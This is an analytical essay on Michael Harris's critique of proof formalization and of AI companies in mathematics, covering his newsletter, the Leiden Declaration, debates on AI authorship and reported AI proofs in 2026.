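Harris started his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that summer, aiming to write about 3,000 words every two weeks. The first post links it to the book, in which he had criticised people who call mathematics useful without asking from whose point of view. He now meant to treat the word "progress" the same way. He wrote that unless mathematicians could find an alternative to the usual measures of utility, the people who make such decisions would declare his vocation obsolete. He had no problem with the belief that mechanization was part of the future of mathematics, but he doubted that it was the whole of it.

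Advocates say that mechanization will make mathematics better at achieving its goals. Harris's main argument is that so large a change would also alter the goals, so the word "mathematics" would no longer mean the same thing afterward. He calls the question of whether mechanization will make mathematics better "literally nonsensical", though he allows that one can ask whether mechanization is a good thing.

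This goes too far, though standards of proof have changed before. In the January talk, Harris guessed that for most of the eighteenth century an argument from triangles counted as the proof that the derivative of sine is cosine, and said that anyone who thinks the nineteenth-century proof is better must explain why. Many mathematicians could, for instance by pointing out that the later methods also catch errors that pictures hide. The wish to avoid publishing false theorems is surely one goal that survives when others change.

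Harris also made it a rule not to predict what mathematicians will do, to present the views he opposed in their strongest form, and to deny all technical knowledge of proof checkers, since "my understanding of the technicalities should never be an issue". In 2015, he had misunderstood a technical point and so reached the wrong conclusion about routine steps.

He wrote in the same post that some colleagues were already predicting the end of human mathematics. But in a survey of proof assistants that December, Buzzard (2021) said that computers "will not be putting us out of a job" and promised to eat his hat if one proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about primes, on its own within a decade.

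### The Central Dogma

In January 2022 Harris criticized the theory of proof that he thought lay behind the enthusiasm for computer checking. A formal derivation is a list of formulas in a symbolic language, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier formulas. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that an ordinary mathematical statement is a theorem "if and only if" its formal counterpart has such a derivation. On Avigad's view, mathematicians who judge a proof correct are in effect judging that a derivation exists, whether or not they would describe it that way.

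Harris called this the Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism. He took the name from a lecture in which Giuseppe Longo compared formalism to the "central dogma" of molecular biology, Francis Crick's principle that information passes from genes into proteins and never back. In Harris's view, a proof is more a social process than an object. Wiles's proof, for example, started an open-ended conversation in which ten experts might each give a different version and all be right.

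He illustrated this with an experience of his own. In a new preprint, he read that something "contradicts Harris's Theorem 2.5.6". He panicked, because he had published the theorem more than thirty years earlier and could no longer follow his own notation. Then he realised that he was reading a proof by contradiction. The authors had assumed the opposite of what they wanted to prove and were using his theorem to rule it out. He worked this out from a general principle about the objects involved, without checking any formal steps.

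The story is good evidence of how mathematicians read, but it does not count against Avigad, who never said that they have derivations in mind. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians are right so often when formal derivations are long and fragile and informal proofs look quite different from them. He credits the ways mathematicians organise their arguments, and Harris's general principle could well be one of these. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same material. He argues that Avigad's observations about practice do not threaten critics of the formal view and look much like what those critics had wanted.

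Harris is more convincing on what proofs are for. In the January talk he listed other reasons to admire a proof, including its beauty, the understanding it gives and its influence on later work, and said that checking correctness is almost always routine by comparison. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy preprint that cites him, likewise treats formal correctness as secondary to the goals of proof. Avigad could accept all of this, since one can define correctness without saying how much it matters. One Silicon Reckoner reader suggested replacing "dogma" with "thesis", and stating it as the claim that every rigorous proof can be formalized. "Thesis" is fairer, because a single rigorous proof that could not be formalized would refute the claim. Harris later apologised to Avigad in a footnote for misrepresenting his intentions and withdrew the word "militant", but he kept "unsubstantiated"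 in case Avigad had meant to describe what mathematicians actually do.

### Boredom, and other people's fun

Lean users had been discussing Harris on their public chat forum for months before he noticed. In December 2021 the mathematician Patrick Massot posted an essay there that described some people as frightened of formalization. In *Why formalize mathematics*, Massot (2021) told the others that he meant Harris, whose "non-sense ramblings" he did not want to advertise. In the same conversation, Avigad compared formalization to typesetting, "just a tool to help us do mathematics better".

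Harris replied early in 2022 that his reaction was "not fear, nor upset, nor any impulse to attack, but rather boredom". He had not programmed since before 1994, and expected that finishing a program would please him about as much as weeding his garden, but without the fresh air. He teased Lean users by calling symbolic logic the place "where theorems go to die", but admitted in a footnote that he did not quite believe this.

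In his serious reply, Harris distinguished between formalism as a value and formalism as a point of view. People who hold it as a value find formalizing interesting, enlightening or fun. Harris did not object to that, and told the Lean users that "your pleasures are none of my business". The point of view is that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt formalization and will eventually have to. He admitted that nobody on the forum was advocating this, though Nuccio had found it "very nice" to imagine some authority enforcing it. Anne Baanen, another Lean user, had pointed out that formalization is an activity and formalism a doctrine. A person can enjoy writing proofs in Lean without believing that proofs are nothing more than strings of symbols. Harris agreed that his title conflated formalization with formalism.

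An ethic of pleasure therefore gives Harris no grounds to object to people who enjoy formalizing, since they pass Ruskin's test. He also cannot easily call their pleasure a lesser one. Larvor reads the book as saying that the pleasure of mathematics comes from understanding, and formalizers say that they gain understanding too. Buzzard claims that students who formalize something they already understand come to "really understand it", and Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that a proof assistant had changed how she thinks about writing proofs. Harris's own boredom is not evidence about anyone else's experience. A machine that feels nothing does fail Ruskin's test, however, and Harris said that he objected to hiring machines as colleagues if they did not enjoy the work.

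Harris's appeal to pleasure is slightly stronger against compulsory formalization, since requiring everyone to do work that many find dull would reduce total pleasure. But mathematicians already require dull work of one another. Someone who loves guessing theorems and hates proving them must still prove them, because other people need to rely on the results. Harris also weakened his case by saying that compulsory formalization would affect the content of mathematics as little as compulsory LaTeX, though it would disrupt a mathematician's train of thought considerably more.

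Harris has to fall back on professional autonomy, which supports his advice that computer scientists who want to reform mathematics "can just butt out". But Buzzard and Massot are mathematicians. If they persuaded enough colleagues and the journals followed, the profession would have used its autonomy to adopt a rule that Harris finds tedious. He could then object on grounds of autonomy only if something other than persuasion, such as the technology industry's money, had won the others over.

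## AI companies, authorship and the book's values, 2022 to 2026

Harris was already bothered by the technology industry's money when he replied to the Lean users in early 2022. In that Silicon Reckoner post, he described a colleague who shared his reservations about a collaboration between mathematicians and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The colleague could not say so publicly because of a confidentiality agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. Harris wrote that he would happily have used deep learning to finish one of his own projects, but that such agreements ruled out any dealings with Google "or its neighbors".

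Harris was just as wary of donors. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had given Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics. Harris had insinuated that Hoskinson wanted a hostile takeover of part of mathematics, and he declined to apologise. He granted that universities have always depended on gifts from rich people and that every job limits what one can say. But he doubted that Hoskinson would welcome open criticism from people working in a centre that bore his name.

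Harris gave no example of Hoskinson silencing anyone. The confidentiality agreement is better evidence because it had already kept a mathematician from publicly criticising other mathematicians' work, although Harris heard of it indirectly. Mathematicians have little professional autonomy if those who know most about a project cannot discuss it with their colleagues.

### Who decides

At the time, Harris was putting off a review of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines that pursue fixed objectives. Harris thought the book contained little about mathematics, but it interested him because it showed how people who could do something about technological change think about its inevitability.

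Inevitability became Harris's main theme in 2025. At the annual US mathematics meeting in Seattle that January, he gave a talk called "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", and he posted the slides in March. He pursued the same line in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a newsletter post about an article by Tao, a Fields medallist. Harris conceded that Tao made "a pretty good case" that mathematicians would like what AI could do for them, but complained that he left out the technology industry's own agenda and wrote as though technology developed by itself. In 2021 Harris had expected publishers and leaders of the profession to impose machine checking, but by 2025 he was asking about the technology companies.

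That summer he attended a conference of algebraic geometers in Fort Collins, Colorado, and learned that more than a few of his colleagues had worked with AI companies. Some had helped write benchmarks, sets of test problems that companies use to measure their models. One told him it was a chance to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared AI to a bulldozer and thought it better to sit on top than to stand in its path. In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, Harris called this attitude "progressive defeatism", meaning that his colleagues expected to lose and were retreating in the hope of saving some of what they valued.

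Harris had meanwhile written his own benchmark. He posted two questions in April 2025 and the full list in July. He wanted problems of intrinsic interest to mathematics, whereas his colleagues in Fort Collins had been writing problems to the industry's specifications. He set a deadline in 2026 and promised to replace any problem solved before then, though he thought it unlikely that any would be. He also said he had started thinking about a few of them himself.

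The distinction follows from the book, where a problem gets its meaning from a tradition of people who care about it. But AI companies can still use such problems for publicity. If a model solved one that number theorists care about, that would advertise the model's maker better than any score on an artificial test.

### From banks to AI companies

Harris made his fullest case against the companies in *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay for Boston Review. Like the book, the essay begins with pleasure. The Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes told his queen, when he accepted a prize from her, that mathematicians chose their profession because they liked it. His compatriot Pierre Deligne said he had chosen it when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Harris calls such work "unalienated labor", a term from Marx, who considered workers alienated when what they make belongs to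 someone else and they have no say in it.

As an example of the opposite, Harris cites an e-mail his department received in January 2026. A firm called Handshake AI offered senior researchers between $185 and $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. The client would own the results, and the experts would presumably never learn who the client was. Harris puts these experts on the same spectrum as people who have tagged images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for less than $2 an hour. The comparison is fair as far as ownership goes, but a tenured professor can turn down the work more easily than someone who may need the money.

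Harris also asks why a company would want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies, roughly, that the primes are distributed as randomly as possible. He rejects the suggestion that the reason is encryption, because computer calculations had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. He thinks the companies value mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, and so as a step towards a general intelligence that they can sell. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter". Proving a famous theorem also brings a company attention and then investment.

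The banks in the book's chapter on finance wanted pricing models and graduates who could build them. They changed what students hoped for and what food their departments could afford, but they had no particular interest in whether anyone proved the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. AI companies do want theorems of that kind, and machines that can prove them. AI is therefore much harder for a number theorist to avoid than finance was, because the industry's product is the number theorist's own skill.

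Secrecy is another difference. Banks kept their trading models secret, but Harris says that pure mathematics "only makes sense as a gift economy", in which proofs and ideas are free for anyone to use and there are no trade secrets. This is too strong as a historical claim. Mathematicians working for British intelligence discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and their employer kept them secret until 1997. Those mathematicians were surely still doing mathematics. Harris needs only the weaker claim that nobody outside could learn from their work or correct it.

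The weaker claim does apply to AI. In March 2026 DeepMind announced that its system Aletheia had proved an interesting theorem in algebraic geometry on its own. Harris points out that commercial secrecy and confidentiality agreements hide how the company trained it. Twenty-eight people signed the article introducing the system, about a quarter of them mathematicians. Harris asks how much its supposed independence owed to human experts.

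The essay's title comes from a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which too much reliance on AI eventually destroys human knowledge. Harris thinks a more immediate danger is that plausible machine-written papers will overwhelm referees. Like Shulman, he points out that even if every paper came with a computer-checkable version, someone would still have to compare the two.

### The Leiden Declaration

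In September 2025 Harris was one of 60 participants at a conference on mechanization at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. Harris (2026) recounts in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that 16 of them then began to draft the Leiden Declaration, which they released on 2 June 2026. It sets out what its drafters see as the values of mathematics and the threats to them, and makes recommendations to mathematicians, their societies, policymakers and the industry. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by 11 June, and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

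The Declaration affirms that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence" in their research, and warns that the industry's involvement threatens the subject's autonomy. It also asks mathematicians not to help develop technology for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance or the undermining of democracy. According to Harris's essay, the drafters agreed completely on that clause, but the paragraphs about the industry were a compromise. Some drafters avoided AI altogether and others worked with the companies.

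Harris tells readers of Boston Review to interpret "autonomy" as "unalienated labor" and "flourishing" as "understanding". These interpretations are his own, and someone who works happily with an AI company could sign the Declaration without accepting that autonomy means unalienated labor.

In July the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia, where Harris sat on a panel about the Declaration. By then it had more than 3,300 signatures, and he thought it had become something of a consensus. In August he posted *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, which argues that signing it was nevertheless not "strictly rational", because nobody can derive the decision from self-evident axioms by the rules of logic. People sign because the text agrees with their values. Harris calls this political in Aristotle's sense, since it concerns the common good, and by the same standard the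 industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians is also political.

Harris uses "rational" so narrowly here that hardly any decision would qualify. There can be better or worse reasons for holding a value, even if it cannot be proved. He is right, though, that a computer-checked proof cannot settle who should control mathematics, and neither he nor the companies can offer a proof on that question.

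Harris was frustrated in Philadelphia that speakers kept treating AI as a natural phenomenon, a "massive exogenous force". He sees it as the product of decisions by a tiny group of extremely rich and powerful people. This is his answer to the colleague's bulldozer comparison, since a bulldozer has a driver. It doesn't mean that mathematicians can stop AI, but it does make it reasonable to ask something of the people directing it, as the Declaration does.

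Harris noted that, as of 31 July, no signatory had listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon, and he concluded that the industry was hostile. This inference is weak, because employees may have had other reasons for not signing, and several people from the start-up AxiomMath did sign.

### Can an AI be an author?

The most disputed passage of the Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to human beings and "should not be given to automated systems". This was one of the reasons Gowers had not signed by the end of July. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, picks out problems and solves many of them, with a computer checking every solution. He says this would leave nothing for a human being to take credit or responsibility for. Hales, who organised the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, told Harris in Philadelphia that he was withholding his signature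 for the same reason.

Both men cited the counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a result whose rightful author is an AI. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A large square grid gives about 2n such pairs. Erdős knew that other arrangements give slightly more, and he conjectured that none gives many more. The counterexample consists of arrangements that give many more.

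OpenAI also defends naming AI systems in bylines. In a statement that Silicon Reckoner quotes, the company says attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced", and that naming human authors for a proof produced entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this rule, since such bylines publicize its systems. Its argument about honesty is still a good one, because mathematicians would not let a professor sign a proof that a student had found alone.

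Harris answers that authorship is a social status with a history. He relies on Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?", which he had discussed in a few paragraphs of the book. Foucault finds three selves in a mathematical treatise. The first is the person who wrote it at a particular time and place. The second is the "I" of the proofs, a position any reader can take by accepting the rules. The third tells readers what the work means, what obstacles came up and which problems are still open. Harris added in the book that the way mathematicians share out credit, and with it authority, has real consequences.

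He takes further examples from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics, where experiments grew too large for anyone to say who had performed them. In 1988 one collaboration at Stanford ruled that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers would also be authors of the first. In 1994 another, at Fermilab near Chicago, required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. The physicists agreed on twelve because they needed a rule, not because they had deduced the number.

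These examples support Harris's claim that authorship is a convention, but they don't favour his side of the dispute, because mathematicians could agree to extend the convention to machines, as the physicists extended theirs to engineers. He therefore proposes, as a personal view, that only something that intends to be an author should count as one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the pile would not be its author. He asks whether Gowers's autonomous AI would have intentions at all and, if it did, why it would want to be a mathematician and not a ballet dancer.

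The blocks are a poor comparison for a system that tries one approach, finds a mistake and tries another. Whether that amounts to intention is an open question in philosophy, and Harris does not pursue it. His criterion may exclude the AI as an author, but it does not make the person who typed in the problem an author either, so a fully automated result might have none. The Declaration credits the "collective human labor" behind every result, which presumably includes the work of the people whose papers the system learned from, who are too many to list in a byline.

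Harris is more convincing on responsibility. Nobody proposed blaming the Union Carbide tank that leaked gas at Bhopal in India during the decades courts spent deciding who was responsible. Authors have to say whose ideas they used even after a computer has checked their proof, but Gowers assumes the check leaves nothing to answer for. A commenter on the post complains that a recent OpenAI paper failed to cite relevant earlier work in its first problem.

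A much larger quarrel of this kind followed in September, after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof checker cannot establish where the method came from, and somebody has to be answerable for that. A journal could meet both concerns by stating that an AI found the proof and requiring a named person to vouch for the paper, including its debts to other people.

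Harris says that his own analysis and the arguments of Gowers and Hales are beside the point, because mathematicians will settle the question by political means. This underrates argument, since people who vote on a journal's policy can still be persuaded.

### Forbidding formalization

In the same post, Harris considers adding a condition to his future papers that nobody may formalize them, though he does not expect anyone to obey it. He wants to express his opinion that formalizing research is almost always a stultifying waste of time, and to show that it is at least conceivable for humans to make decisions about the future of mathematics.

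Hales called the idea irresponsible and suggested that Harris's example would end up licensing industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Harris replies that this prospect is exceedingly remote, and he is thoroughly convinced that formalized mathematics will accompany the development of autonomous weapons and reliable mass surveillance. Hales later explained that he had not meant literal bridges, and he mentioned notorious software bugs. Harris says he fully accepts the need for formal methods in checking software.

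Neither prediction has much to do with a paper on number theory, since translating one of Harris's theorems into Lean will hardly affect the safety of an airplane or the accuracy of a weapon. The better objection comes from Harris himself. Two months earlier he had written that proofs do not count as mathematics unless they are freely available, and in 2022 he had told the Lean users that their pleasures were none of his business. It is also odd to give a gift and then restrict how its recipients use it. The Declaration defends a mathematician's choice to refuse to formalize, but forbidding others to formalize restricts their choice.

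### After the proofs of 2026

AI soon changed the circumstances of the argument. *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* (Tsingos, 2026) describes how 25 Fields medallists responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement within three days with an open letter criticising AI companies for using unsolved problems to test their models. A month later, OpenAI released 722 papers generated by its models. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, lamented that the papers solved every problem he had been working on.

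On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof in Lean ran to 17 million lines. Harris had written in June that many mathematicians dreaded a million-line proof of this theorem, which they would see as the defeat of human understanding. In 2021 Buzzard had promised to eat his hat if a computer proved the hypothesis alone within a decade. That condition may not have been met, because Alpöge was involved.

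Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that computing the permanent, a way of combining the numbers in a square table, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computers can quickly work out the determinant, whose formula differs from the permanent's only in some plus and minus signs. Scott Aaronson reported in a November 2026 blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that both proofs have versions for Lean. Lance Fortnow, in "VP ≠ VNP" the same month, called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now".

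These events overturned Harris's forecast. In 2022 he wrote that formalization was a marginal concern for mathematicians and would likely remain one, though he added that enormous sums from the technology industry might alter the mathematical population, "and then all bets are off". The money came, but mathematicians did not have to learn to like programming, because machines could now write the formal proofs for them.

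The mechanical surrogate mathematicians of the book's introduction also now exist, at least as provers of theorems. Harris pictured them as cheap goods saturating a market, but so far a few companies own the best ones and give the theorems away. This fits his later account of theorems as trophies better than it fits the book's image.

None of this explains what the theorems are for. Harris wrote in June that mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they wanted to know the reason for it. Lean can confirm 17 million lines without giving anyone such a reason. Someone still has to find it in those lines, and whoever does will gain the understanding that Harris has always said mathematicians work for. The book's ethic of pleasure is under more threat than its ethic of understanding. Harris had said that solved problems no longer offer the pleasure mathematicians seek, and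 Duminil-Copin lost a whole research programme of unsolved problems at once.

Other mathematicians have since taken up Harris's question. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) was already devoted to what they value about doing mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result, Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, asked whether the goal is human understanding or new truths, and whether people do mathematics because it is beautiful and enjoyable or because it is useful. He answered that it is all of these, and that mathematicians have long used some of them as proxies for others. As long as only people could prove hard theorems, a department that paid for theorems also got understanding and teaching, so nobody had to specify which of these it was paying for.

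András Juhász of Oxford puts the opposing view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries, and sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. This is a strong argument against slowing AI down for the sake of mathematicians' enjoyment, but a weaker reply to Harris's complaint about control, because the companies can choose not to publish what their systems discover. Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, which will need funding even when it produces no new theorems.

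Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose replacing the profession's "ownership culture", which rewards priority and publication records, with one that rewards understanding, judgment and communication. A hiring committee would rely more on talks and discussion than on a list of papers. The change would bring academic careers closer to the internal goods that Harris describes and remove some rungs from his charisma ladder.

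Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, shares Harris's objection to fatalism. He says that asking what will happen to mathematics, as people usually do, treats mathematicians as spectators, and he urges them to ask what they want to happen. Some have begun telling AI companies directly what they want. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians have formed an unpaid group to advise OpenAI, and any other AI company that wants advice, on how to release mathematical results responsibly. They plan to publish their recommendations, which the companies will be free to ignore.
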